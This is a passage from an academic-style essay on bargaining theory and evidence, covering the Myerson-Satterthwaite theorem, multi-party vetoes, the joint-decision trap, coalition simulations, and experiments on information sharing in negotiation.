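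Free-form messages also seem to help. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer, while mobile users still could not. Backus, Blake and colleagues compare the two groups in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (2023) and estimate that breakdowns fell by 14 per cent among users who wrote messages because of the change. Users took up the feature at once but the benefit came later, which suggests that they had to learn what to write.

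### Ways round the theorem

Some exceptions depend on details of the model. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then brings about every worthwhile trade, since the only one is between a seller whose cost is 1 and a buyer whose value is 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite, who give this example, note that it fails as soon as all the costs and values in between have even a small chance of occurring.

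A more serious exception concerns the theorem's assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that full efficiency becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if what they would pay depends strongly on their wealth. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. This matters most when the stakes are large relative to a party's wealth, as when a family buys a house. The original assumption is probably more accurate for a government bargaining over a small part of its budget.

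#### Agreeing before the parties know their figures

In 1979, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found procedures that give parties an incentive to be honest, need no outside money and carry out every worthwhile trade. The only condition they dropped was that parties who already know what a trade is worth to them must be willing to take part.

In the uniform case, their method leads to a simple rule. The object goes to whoever reports the higher figure, and the buyer pays the seller

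1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands. If the buyer raises its report slightly, its chance of getting the object rises by the same amount, and its payment rises by that amount times the reported value. The extra chance is worth the money until the report reaches the true value, and no further. The seller faces the same calculation in reverse.

Before learning their own figures, both parties expect to gain 1/12 from this rule, so both would sign. Afterwards, a buyer with value *v* expects *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if *v* is below about 0.41. A buyer with a value of 0.2 who faces a seller with a cost of 0.6 pays 0.09 and gets nothing. About four in ten buyers and four in ten sellers would leave once they knew their own figures. The rule works only if the parties commit to it before learning those figures and cannot withdraw later.

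#### Sharing ownership at the start

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that the theorem depends on one party owning the whole object. Suppose instead that two partners each own half of a firm, and each privately values the whole firm at between 0 and 1. Each submits a sealed price for the whole firm, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two prices.

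The partners still do not bid honestly. Each does best by bidding two thirds of its value plus 1/6. A partner with a value above 1/2 will probably buy, so it bids below its value, and one with a value below 1/2 will probably sell, so it bids above its value. But because both follow the same rule, the partner who values the firm more always bids more and gets it. In the auction between buyer and seller, the buyer adds only 1/12 to two thirds of its value while the seller adds 1/4 to two thirds of its cost, and this difference prevents some worthwhile trades.

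The partners take part voluntarily. The partner with the least to gain is one whose value is exactly 1/2, and even it expects to gain 1/24. In terms of the earlier proof, the two partners must now gain a total of 1/12 on average to have reason to be honest, and the reallocation yields an average of 1/6. Full efficiency does not require equal shares. In the uniform case, it is possible as long as the smaller share is at least about 21 per cent.

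The no-agreement outcome therefore affects how much the parties can achieve, as well as how they divide it. Two countries that each hold half the rights to a fish stock can, in principle, transfer all the rights to the one that values them more. If one country holds all the rights, the two are again in the position of a seller and a buyer.

### More than one issue

When the parties have private information, whether adding issues makes agreement easier, as the two-issue example suggests, depends on how the values of the issues combine. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) show this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* for two different assets and two parties who can pay each other. Each party privately knows how much it values each asset separately and how much it values the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes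 if it is worth less.

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | Full efficiency impossible | Possible in some cases |
| **Substitutes** | Possible in some cases | Full efficiency impossible |

If one party owns both of two complementary objects, the original problem remains, because splitting the pair is never efficient and the parties are in effect bargaining over a single object. If each party owns one, the gain from combining them can be large enough to remove the problem. For example, if two firms each hold a patent worth at most 10 on its own, and the two patents together are worth more than 20 to either firm, combining them is worthwhile whatever the exact values.

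If the assets are substitutes and each party owns one, full efficiency is impossible whatever the distribution of values. Each party values the other's asset less as an addition to its own than it would value that asset by itself, but may still demand a high price for its own. This is surprising because spreading ownership helps the partners in a firm. A party that owns both substitutes may gain by giving one away, but the proof relies on cases in which holding both is a burden, such as patents with maintenance fees. Figueroa and Skreta acknowledge that this second result fails if owners can discard an unwanted asset at no cost. If the two assets are identical, so that a single number describes each party's private information, spreading ownership can help even with substitutes.

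Linking many separate issues can also limit exaggeration. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that parties who link many independent decisions can come close to full efficiency. If a party normally cares strongly about a quarter of the issues, the procedure can let it claim a strong interest in only a quarter of them. The party then does best to use those claims on the issues it does care strongly about. This works well with 100 similar issues, but with two or three the right number of claims is hard to set.

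### Whether the theorem covers the invention of new options

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that each party knows exactly what might be traded and how much they value it, but negotiators in joint problem-solving often know neither. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the search for new options. Once the parties find one, however, they still have to divide its gains, and they can foresee this while searching.

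Bac's model, which includes the mining company and its misleading clauses, shows how this foresight weakens the search. Each party chooses how much effort to put in, and they split the resulting value equally. Suppose that efforts *x* and *y* create a value of 8(*xy*)^¼. If each spends 4, they create 16, and each is left with 4 after its costs. But at that level, a little more effort costs a party as much as it adds to the total, and the party receives only half of what it adds. Each therefore cuts back until it spends 1. They create 8, and each is left with 3, although neither has hidden anything or lied.

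Deception is also more tempting early in the talks. Suppose there are two rounds, the parties collect everything at the end, and they value a point received one round later at 0.8 of a point. They then put less effort into the first round. Measured at the end of the talks, a sincere proposal earns the proposer 2.4 points in the first round and 3 in the second. If a successful deception would earn 2.7, the proposer would mislead in the first round but not in the second. When inspection is too burdensome, the other party rejects every first-round proposal, and substantive negotiation begins only in the second round. An early impasse is therefore weak evidence that the parties have nothing to gain from each other.

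Chang and colleagues add a joint search to the standard economic model of bargaining, which goes back to John Nash. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-agreement values. In the two-issue example, this is the full trade, where each party gains 30. When the parties can pay each other, a general form of the solution gives each party its no-agreement value plus a share of the surplus that reflects its bargaining power.

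The main example is a land dispute in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein. If an oil company evicted a group of farmers, the farmers would get 0 and the company 400. If it let them stay for a few years and farming did not interfere with the oil work, the farmers would get 100 and the company 500. If farming did interfere, both would get nothing. With even odds, letting them stay has an expected total value of 300, so without further information the company evicts them. Letting them stay is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least two thirds, and finding out takes effort from both sides.

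If the company will get 60 per cent of any surplus, both sides find the investigation worthwhile. If it will get 80 per cent, the farmers expect too little to take part, and the company is left with the 400 that eviction is worth to it. The farmers also refuse if the company's share is 60 per cent but eviction is worth 460 to it, because there is less surplus to find, even though their own position without an agreement has not changed. In the real dispute, a government official intervened and discovered that the company would not need the land until after the farmers' harvest.

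A ban on payments can help both sides when power is very unequal. The farmers would have a reason to join the search, because the company could not afterwards bargain them out of the 100 that they get from staying. But under such a ban, the parties may reject an alternative with a higher total because one of them would lose by it.

Chang and colleagues deliberately leave out private information because they think joint problem-solving is better described as learning together than as guessing at each other's secrets. In practice, the failures in their model may be hard to tell apart from those that private information causes. Farmers who refuse to take part may not expect the search to be worthwhile, or they may be holding out for better terms.

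Invention can also remove the conditions that the theorem requires. In the uniform case, the parties miss trades because they cannot be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Suppose they find a way to make the object worth 1 more to every buyer. Values then run from 1 to 2 while costs still run from 0 to 1, so both parties can always accept a fixed price of 1 without revealing anything. A large enough joint gain can thus keep private information from preventing the trade. But if the parties find two such improvements, each favouring a different side, each party may again hide the one that suits the other, as in de Clippel and Eliaz's model.

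## Why the conflict grows with the number of parties

A and B had only each other to persuade. In treaty talks, dozens of governments, sometimes more than a hundred, may have to agree, and most of the obstacles grow faster than the number of governments. Private information causes some of these obstacles, but others would remain even if everyone told the truth.

### Vetoes

Suppose one party makes a proposal that benefits it, and any other party can block the proposal. Scharpf and Mohr calculate the chance of success assuming that the parties' interests are unrelated, proposals are random and nobody can compensate anyone else. Each of the other parties is then as likely to lose as to gain, so in talks among *n* parties the chance that all the others accept is 1/2^(*n*−1). This chance is one half for two parties, a quarter for three and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

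Even odds are too pessimistic for most treaties, since diplomats do not draft at random. But in a large group, even much better odds are not enough. If each of 192 other states independently had a 99 per cent chance of gaining from a proposal, the chance that all of them would gain is only about 15 per cent. Shared interests help more. If ten countries belong to two blocs whose members always gain or lose together, a proposal from one bloc has to satisfy only the other, and at even odds its chance of doing so is again one half.

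A plan can also give more parties a veto as it develops. Benz, Scharpf and Zintl (1992), in *Horizontale Politikverflechtung*, studied cooperation between the German states of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, whose governments could see advantages in redrawing the state boundaries. A sensible new state would also have had to include several districts of Lower Saxony south of the Elbe. Under the law of the time, this required referendums in both states, in those districts and in the whole of Lower Saxony. The region would also have lost the bonus Hamburg received as a city-state under the system that evens out revenue among the German states. Neither government thought the change was feasible in the short term.

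### The search for the best combination

Parties who want the best agreement, and not just one that nobody blocks, have to compare many possibilities. If each of *N* parties has *S* options, there are *S*^*N* combinations. With two options each, ten parties have 1,024 combinations, and the 193 member states of the United Nations have a 59-digit number of them. Scharpf and Mohr add that a fair division involves every pair of parties, or *N*(*N* − 1)/2 relationships. Two parties form one pair, ten form 45 and 193 form 18,528.

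By comparison, a party that only wants to know whether anyone objects to its proposal needs to ask *N* − 1 others. Large groups therefore have a practical reason to settle for modest proposals that offend nobody.

The number of combinations is an upper limit, because it assumes that every party's choice affects every other party. In practice, many choices matter to only a few parties, who can settle them separately.

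The search also depends on the honesty of more people. In one of Scharpf and Mohr's examples, four players have two options each, so there are 16 possible outcomes. The best outcome gives the players 73, 76, 99 and 38 points, a total of 286. The second best gives them 48, 23, 79 and 98, a total of 248. Suppose the four agree to adopt whichever outcome has the highest reported total. Even if the other three report honestly, the fourth player can change the result by claiming that the best outcome is worth 0 to it and the second best 100. The reported totals become 248 and 250, so the group picks the second. The fourth player gains 60 points and the group as a whole loses 38.

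### Why each party understates what it would pay

Private information prevents some worthwhile trades between two parties, and it can prevent almost all worthwhile agreements among many. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each party privately knows how much it values a yes, and that value reveals nothing about anyone else's. They prove that, under very mild conditions, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of parties grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows a yes would be efficient.

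Suppose a group of countries is considering a tsunami-warning system that would serve all of them and cost 4 per country. The system is worth either 10 or 2 to each country, with equal probability, and only the country itself knows which. Countries that value it at 2 will pay at most 2, so those that value it at 10 have to make up the difference.

Two countries can split the cost in a way that makes honest reporting worthwhile. If both report a high value, each pays 4. If only one does, it pays 6 and the other pays 2. If neither does, they do not build the system. A high-value country that reports honestly gains 6 or 4, depending on the other country's report, for an average of 5. If it pretends to have the low value, it gains 8 when the other country reports a high value, but nothing otherwise because the system is not built. Its average gain from lying is therefore 4, which is less than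 it gets from reporting honestly.

Among a hundred countries, one lie is very unlikely to stop the project unless the group deliberately makes the project hard to approve. Let *h* be the probability that the project goes ahead when a particular country reports a high value, and *l* the probability when it reports a low one. A high-value country that lies gains at least 8*l*, so it will report honestly only if the group charges it no more than 10*h* − 8*l* on average. A low-value country pays at most 2*l*. The average payment is therefore at most 5*h* − 3*l*, while the average cost is 2*h* + 2*l*. The payments cover the cost only if *l* is no more than 0.6*h*, so a low report has to reduce the project's chances by at least 40 per cent.

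In a large group, a single report can have that much influence only if the group abandons the system in most cases where it is worth building. The table compares how often the system is worth building with how often the group would build it under the best possible procedure.

| Number of countries | Probability that the system is worthwhile | Highest achievable probability of building it |
|---|---|---|
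| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 81% | 64% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Under 2% |

The problem is easier to solve if the group can withhold the warnings from countries that report a low value, because a high-value country then loses by lying. It is also easier if the countries' values depend on a common fact, such as the risk of a tsunami, because the other countries' reports then help to expose a false one. A majority with the power to tax could charge every country 4, but the countries that value the system at 2 would be worse off, and a treaty cannot normally bind a state that refuses to join.

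### More listeners

If A tells B in private that it cares more about the first fish stock, only B can use that information. In a full meeting, everyone hears it. Suppose A's boats need the ports of a third country, C, to reach that stock. A's remark may lead to a trade with B, but C now knows it can charge more for its ports. Other parties can also compare what A has told each of them and act together against A.

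Leaders also bargain with domestic groups while they negotiate with foreign governments, which Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls a *two-level game*. He cites a remark credited to John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, that talks between two sides usually require three agreements, one between the sides and one within each. By the same count, talks among ten governments require eleven agreements.

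Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of national output. President Carter promised to lift controls on the price of American oil by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The three leaders carried out almost the entire package. Putnam argues that the package was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding.

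Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus, but the finance ministry, his coalition partners and the banks opposed it. He acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed into it. If he had told the other leaders that he wanted the stimulus, his opponents at home could have used the admission against him. The act may also have helped him abroad, since a concession looks more valuable when it seems hard to make. American officials were more open with their foreign counterparts, at least in private, and occasionally invited them to press Washington harder on oil imports.

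Keeping information from one audience can therefore make an agreement with another possible. But the more audiences there are, the harder it is for a negotiator to tell each one only what helps to reach an agreement.

### The joint-decision trap

Vetoes do the most lasting damage in standing organisations that members cannot easily leave. Scharpf calls the result the *joint-decision trap*, and in 1988 he saw it in both German federalism and the European Community. Its two main conditions are that member governments make the central decisions themselves and that they must agree unanimously or nearly so.

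The founding agreement usually benefits every member, because each could otherwise have acted alone. Later, failure to agree leaves the old policy in force, so a single government that still prefers it can block a change even after circumstances have changed. Suppose each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of being better off under the outdated policy. The chance that no member wants to keep it is 53 per cent with six members and 28 per cent with twelve. The Community had grown from six members to twelve by the time Scharpf wrote.

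His main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which supported farm prices. West Germany had accepted the policy in exchange for a common market in industrial goods, and insisted on high prices to protect its farmers' incomes. The high prices led to huge surpluses, for which Europeans paid once as consumers and again as taxpayers. As a large net contributor to the budget, Germany had a financial interest in limiting the cost. But by the time it understood how fast the cost would grow, any change required unanimity. A shortage of money forced a partial reform in 1984, which included milk quotas and a cut in the border payments that had favoured German farmers. Germany then compensated its farmers with national subsidies.

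Scharpf also explains why governments in such a system tend to drift from joint problem-solving into distributive bargaining. Joint problem-solving sometimes requires a government to accept a loss and trust the others to do the same for it later. An honest disagreement about the organisation's aims can look like a betrayal of that trust, and if one government retaliates, the others may too.

A distribution rule can protect the search for joint gains only while everyone considers it fair. The German states often divided federal funds by simple measures such as population or the number of registered cars. When that was impossible, states that lost ground relative to the others at least kept their previous amounts. Under a less obvious rule in the Community, West Germany paid more because it gained most from the industrial market. When the same rules for contributions left Britain with a large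 bill, it considered them unfair, and the members could not agree on new ones. Even the temporary adjustments of 1984 came only after Britain had threatened to leave and the agricultural policy was close to bankruptcy. Governments that distrust the division also have reason to use their vetoes on other questions to improve their share.

Scharpf did not think hidden preferences mattered much in either case, because there were few governments and their interests were well known. The trap therefore shows that distributive conflict can spoil joint problem-solving even when the parties have few secrets.

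He defines the trap as an arrangement that tends to produce worse policies than a unitary government of similar size could, but that everyone with the power to change it prefers to any small reform. He excludes one-off negotiations and associations that members can easily leave. He thought escape was unlikely but possible, and that the wider use of majority voting agreed in 1986 might change little. The member states have since built much of the single market and adopted a common currency, so the trap constrained them less than he expected, at least in these areas.

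### A long future and hard bargaining

Repeated dealings make agreements easier to enforce. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future can also make agreements harder to reach. In his model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then must enforce it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A patient state may delay the agreement to hold out for terms that will benefit it for years.

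Suppose A and B can choose between two treaties. One gives A 60 points a year and B 50, and the other gives A 50 and B 60. Without a treaty, each gets 30. B can accept the treaty that favours A at once, or hold out for *k* years until A gives in. Compared with accepting at once, B loses 20 points a year while it holds out and gains 10 points a year afterwards. Holding out is worthwhile if δ^*k* is at least 2/3, where δ is the discount factor for one year.

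If δ is 0.5, B would not wait even a year. If δ is 0.9, B would wait up to three years to get its way, and if δ is 0.99, up to 40 years. A has the same incentive, so both may hold out, each hoping the other will give in first. When a treaty needs the consent of many states, any of them can hold out, and each may leave it to the others to make the concession that saves the treaty.

Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than earlier theories, which treated cooperation mainly as a problem of enforcement. If he is right, negotiators also have less reason to take comfort in repeated dealings, because the prospect of retaliation may discourage A from deceiving B but not from openly insisting on a larger share.

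### Packages and side payments

Additional parties and issues also create opportunities, and Sebenius has argued that negotiators can improve a deal by adding them. Suppose that A wants to fish in B's waters, B wants C to stop polluting a river, and C wants to use A's port. No two of them can trade, because in each pair only one side has something the other wants, but all three together can make a deal that gives each what it wants. Similarly, the leaders at Bonn could combine German spending, American oil prices and Japanese growth in a single package.

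Payments can also overcome vetoes. Suppose A and B split both fish stocks equally, and moving to the full trade would raise their combined total from 100 to 120 points. A neighbour, C, would lose 15 points and can block the change. A and B can pay C 15 and still have 5 to share. If C would lose more than 20, their gain would not cover its loss, but the change would then leave the three parties worse off in total.

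This works well only if C tells the truth about its loss, and the problem gets worse with more neighbours. Suppose four neighbours would each lose 3 points, and the trade would leave 8 points after compensating them all. If one neighbour claims to lose 6, the claims total 15 and the trade still goes ahead, so that neighbour gains by exaggerating. If all four do the same, the claims total 24 and A and B give up. Each neighbour may reason that its own exaggeration won't stop the trade, but together they prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone.

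When the parties can't pay each other, they can combine several issues in a package and trade across them. According to Benz and colleagues, negotiators who can use payments or packages could in principle do as well as an ideal central government, if gathering information and negotiating took no time or effort. But packages require more of both, because the parties have to value and compare more things.

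Some losses are also hard to compensate by any means. Scharpf gives three examples:

- A government may regard a loss of sovereignty as something no payment can make good.
- The parties may not know who will lose, when or how much.
- The situation may leave the parties worse off overall, so that the gains are too small to cover the losses.

### A simulation of small coalitions

Scharpf and Mohr used a computer simulation to test how well different forms of negotiation work as the number of players grows. Each player had a few policy options, and every combination of choices gave each player a random payoff between 0 and 100. Each run started from a status quo, which was either the combination with the lowest total payoff or one picked at random. Players looked only one move ahead.

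In the simplest version with vetoes, a player could change its own policy only if no other player lost by it. In the bargaining version, it could also make a change that hurt others if it compensated them out of its own gain. The table gives the average improvement over 30 runs with two options per player, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible total payoff and 1 the highest.

| Method and starting point | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
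|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes only, from the lowest total | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Vetoes only, from a random point | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Compensation, from the lowest total | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Compensation, from a random point | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A random starting point is on average about halfway up the scale, so there is less room for improvement and more players have something to lose. Vetoes are therefore least harmful when the existing situation is bad for almost everyone.

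Compensation helped when there were four or eight players but hardly helped when there were twelve. Random payoffs explain much of this. From a random starting point, a change makes each of the other players lose about 17 points on average, counting those who gain as losing nothing. With eleven other players, the losses to be compensated total about 183 points. The player proposing the change can never gain more than 100, and the others who gain do not contribute to the compensation.

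Removing the vetoes did not solve the problem. When players adjusted their own policies in response to each other, groups of two reached a stable outcome in 90 of 100 runs, but groups of twelve did so in only 6.

The best results came from small coalitions. In these runs, eight players had three options each. A few of them formed a coalition, pooled their options and looked for the combination that was best for the coalition as a whole. They then had to compensate any outsider who would lose. Coalitions of two or three members achieved between two thirds and three quarters of the highest total all eight could have reached together. Without compensation, and starting from a random point, a coalition needed five or six members before the total rose noticeably.

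Small coalitions did well partly because their members could change several policies at once and pool the gains to compensate the losers. A coalition of three had 27 policy combinations to consider, while a coalition of all eight would have had 6,561. Coalitions also had to compensate outsiders, so they could not gain by making them worse off. When Scharpf and Mohr let coalitions impose their choice on everyone else, adding a member sometimes reduced the combined total for all parties, because the larger coalition gained less than the outsiders lost.

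They saw a similar pattern in the European Union of the early 1990s, where the Commission could develop a proposal with a few interested governments, but almost all the others could then veto it.

However, the simulation leaves out the negotiator's dilemma. Coalition members tell each other their payoffs truthfully and at no cost, and outsiders report their real losses and accept the minimum compensation. Scharpf and Mohr acknowledge that real parties would misrepresent their preferences and ask for more. The results therefore show that small coalitions can reduce the burden of search and vetoes, but not that they can get outsiders to report their losses honestly.

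The players also care only about their own payoffs, not about doing better than a rival. Scharpf and Mohr warn that such rivalry can prevent agreement even where everyone could gain. In Germany, when one major party controls the lower house of parliament and the other the chamber of the states, competition between the parties disrupts the usual give and take between the federal government and the states.

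## What experiments and real negotiations show

Unlike the players in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, people in a laboratory can lie or keep quiet. In a typical experiment, two volunteers play a buyer and a seller, and each gets a private sheet that lists the points for every possible term. The experimenter has both sheets and can calculate how much of the possible joint gain each pair missed. Nobody can do this for a real treaty, because each government keeps the value it places on each term private and may never have worked it out.

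### Does sharing information raise joint gains?

Theorists had long expected negotiators who exchange information to reach better agreements, but there was little evidence for this when Thompson (1991) ran the two experiments in *Information exchange in negotiation*. In the first, both members of a pair gave information about their interests, or both asked for it. In the second, Thompson told only one member to give or ask for information and gave the other no instructions about communication. Both giving and asking helped negotiators understand the other side more accurately and led to better agreements for the pair, even when only one member did so.

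This fits the simplified game between A and B, in which the total is 115 points if only one party is open and 100 if neither is. Because Thompson decided who would communicate, the improvement can't be explained simply by friendlier pairs talking more.

That explanation is harder to rule out when researchers only observe how much people share. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990) found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient. In the same study, about 40 per cent of all offers were part of a systematic pattern of concessions, but pairs with more such offers did not reach more efficient agreements. This may be because, as in the two-issue example, if A and B each give way gradually on both issues, they end up with half of each and miss the trade.

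Some negotiators share information without being told to once they suspect that their interests and the other side's may not be directly opposed. In *Information Exchange, Toughness, and Integrative Bargaining*, Kemp and Smith (1994) gave negotiators cues to doubt that the total was fixed, and found that the information they exchanged as a result was associated with higher joint profits. Firmness seemed to matter too. A party that gives way easily on something it cares about ends the argument before anyone can find a trade that would have let it keep what it wanted.

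Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon reached a similar conclusion in 2000 after pooling the results of 28 studies. Negotiators who cared about both sides' results did more joint problem-solving and reached higher joint outcomes than selfish negotiators, but not if they were quick to yield. These studies mainly compared motives, so they only indirectly support the case for sharing information.

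More information can also do harm. In a laboratory experiment by Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022), people had to work out both a price and which of several issues to include in a deal. If they could make offers on bundles of issues, they often found the efficient set without knowing what each issue was worth. Additional information raised the agreement rate when there was little to gain, but it could backfire when there was a lot to gain, because bargainers took more risks and disagreed about what was fair.

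Suppose a seller's cost is 50. If the buyer's value is 54, only prices between 50 and 54 suit both, and negotiators who are guessing may miss that range. If the buyer's value is 150, any price between 50 and 150 works. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's value may accept 80, while one who does may hold out for 120.

### Does the open party lose?

In Thompson's experiments, negotiators who gave information did not earn less than their opponents. Weingart and colleagues found that differences in how much information the parties provided did not affect how they divided the outcome. Both results count against the claim that disclosing information reduces a party's share. But the other side can exploit a disclosure only if it recognizes its value and knows how to use it, and volunteers in a short experiment may do neither.

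A later study that Thompson took part in, *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999), did find that negotiators who revealed their preferences were worse off for it, in one small and one large experiment. Experienced negotiators also did much better than naive ones, especially when the issues were distributive and the incentives large. The study's theoretical model predicts a different result when the task is mainly to find joint gains, since the parties then use the information to raise the total.

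The two sets of results are compatible if exploiting other negotiators requires both skill and a motive. Diplomats usually have both, so the 1999 findings probably apply better to treaty talks. The comparison is imperfect because treaty talks often allow more trades than the distributive tasks in which experience helped most.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) controlled what each bargainer knew to test how it mattered who knew which facts. Two players had to divide 100 lottery tickets, with one playing for a $20 prize and the other for $5. An equal division looks fair to people who know only their own prize, but a $5 player who knows both prizes can argue for 80 tickets, which gives each side expected winnings of $4. Agreements did shift towards the $5 player when that player knew both prizes, so the $20 player had good reason to keep the larger prize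 secret. But talks failed more often when the players could not be sure what the other knew.

An offer can reveal as much as an answer to a question. Making the first offer usually helps because the offer pulls the final price towards it, and Weingart and colleagues found that sellers who opened higher ended up with more. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports two experiments on an exception. First movers had the usual advantage when their offer dealt only with distributive issues, but they can lose it when the offer reveals that both sides want the same thing on some issue, because an astute recipient can use that knowledge.

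If a buyer and a seller both want delivery in June, and the seller reveals this in its first offer, the buyer can pretend to need the goods in April and then agree to June in return for a lower price. Kathleen O'Connor and Peter Carnevale studied this tactic in 1997. More than a quarter of their negotiators misrepresented a preference that they shared with the other side, and the tactic worked. It is safer than the bluffs about priorities that can leave A with the wrong fish stock, because the buyer who gives in on April gets the June delivery it wanted.

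Outcomes also depend on whether a party knows what kind of negotiator it faces. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* compared cooperative, individualistic and mixed pairs of negotiators. It found that mixed pairs did as well as cooperative pairs if the cooperator knew the other's orientation. If only the individualist knew, the pair did as badly as two individualists, and the individualist took the larger share of the joint total.

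In the simplified game, when one party deceives an open one, the two together still end up with more than if both had been secretive, but in this experiment they did not. An informed cooperator apparently knows when to be careful and can keep looking for joint gains without giving everything away.

### Groups and teams

Most of these experiments involve two people, and adding a third changes which procedures work well. In 1993, Weingart, Rebecca Bennett and Jeanne Brett had groups of four negotiate over several issues. Groups that discussed all the issues at once learned more about each other's priorities and reached better joint outcomes than groups that settled one issue at a time. Once a group has settled the first issue, its members can no longer trade concessions on it for concessions on the second.

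Thompson, Elizabeth Mannix and Max Bazerman found in 1988 that groups of three reached higher joint outcomes when they had to agree unanimously than when a majority could decide. Suppose a change would give A and B 5 points each and take 30 from C. Under majority rule, A and B can adopt it, although the group loses 20 points overall. If C has to consent, A and B must find out what C wants, and may discover an option that is better for all three.

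In 2002, Bianca Beersma and De Dreu also studied groups of three, some of which contained two members with compatible interests. Groups with such a pair bargained more distributively and reached lower joint outcomes than the others. The two members already formed a majority, so they had less need to explore what the third wanted.

The laboratory results suggest that majority voting has a drawback of its own, because it lets the winners stop searching for proposals early. They do not refute Scharpf's case against unanimity, because three people can ask each other about everything, while 193 governments would need far longer to find a proposal that nobody will veto.

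Governments negotiate through delegations, and adding people to a delegation is different from adding parties to the talks. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose if at least one side was a team. Teams exchanged more information, judged the other side's interests more accurately and found more trades than individuals did. Both teams and their solo opponents expected the team to have an advantage, but the results did not show one. Teams of friends did worse than teams of strangers, and private meetings did not improve teams' performance.

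Later studies have reached mixed results on whether teams outperform individuals, according to *Opening the Negotiation System*, Hemsley's 2024 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University. Hemsley suspects that many of these studies gave teams a task designed for one person on each side.

### When the parties have to return to the table

Negotiation experiments normally end when the parties sign an agreement, but real negotiators then have to carry it out and may meet again when something goes wrong. Hemsley designed a task to study this, in which a film studio and a visual-effects company negotiate three changes to their contract over three weekly sessions. Each session had two issues that allowed a trade and one that did not. Some participants were told to create value and others to claim it, with a bonus of up to $20 for following these instructions well. Of the 391 people who came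 to the first session, 278 kept the same partner throughout and were included in the main analysis.

The film's prospects worsened each week. At first, a cinema release was expected to make a profit of $40 million. By the third session, it was expected to lose $52 million, while cancelling the release would bring in $10 million. After each negotiation, the participants recommended a cinema release, a streaming release or cancellation.

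Hemsley expected negotiators who had tried to create value to trust their partners more, and therefore to stay too long in the failing project. Hemsley accordingly writes in the dissertation's abstract that integrative strategies can do worse than distributive ones when the parties have to renegotiate. The evidence is weak. The planned analysis supported two of 22 hypotheses, and neither concerned staying in the project.

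After those results, Hemsley ran a simpler analysis that did find the expected chain. Participants told to create value trusted their partners more, and those who trusted more were more likely to stick with the film. The combined effect only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.050), and it was no longer significant when Hemsley counted a streaming release as backing out (*p* = 0.81). The simple correlation between the instructions and the final recommendation was 0.01, so the two groups were about equally likely to stick with the film.

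The participants who tried to create value still tended to negotiate better contract terms, clearly so in the first two sessions. The possible danger is that trust later makes partners slow to abandon a bad project, and a treaty can outlive its purpose in the same way. This is plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence for it.

### Evidence from international negotiations

Lynn Wagner compared historical cases in *Problem-Solving and Bargaining in International Negotiations* (2008) and found that sustained problem solving went together with more integrative agreements, as the laboratory results would suggest. But nobody assigned these governments to be open or secretive, so the same circumstances may have produced both the openness and the good agreements. Two countries that disagree only about a border have few trades to look for and little reason to explore each other's interests.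 If they are also negotiating about rivers, ports and tariffs, they have more to explore and more to gain. Openness and joint gains would then go together across the two cases even if openness made no difference.

Trade talks offer a better comparison, because the same governments negotiate different subjects at the same time. Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, reviews the evidence, including Gilbert Winham's study of the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of the 1970s. Governments bargained more distributively over tariff rates than over new trade rules, where they were more flexible and explored more options. In 1965, Walton and McKersie had expected such a difference. A ministry can calculate what a tariff cut will cost the country's steel industry, but it can't be sure who will benefit from a general rule in ten years.

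The Tokyo Round suggests that the subject under negotiation affects how negotiators behave. It does not show whether the tariff negotiators would have found more joint gains by being more open.

A government's alternative to an agreement may also affect both how it negotiates and whether it reaches one. Odell proposed in 2009 that a government becomes more willing to search for joint gains when this alternative gets worse, and less willing when it improves. In a study of the World Trade Organization (WTO), he found that governments often changed the minimum terms they would accept, and that these changes were probably critical to breaking deadlocks. If he is right, some agreements that seem to result from a more open style may instead result from governments learning that their alternatives were worse than they had thought.

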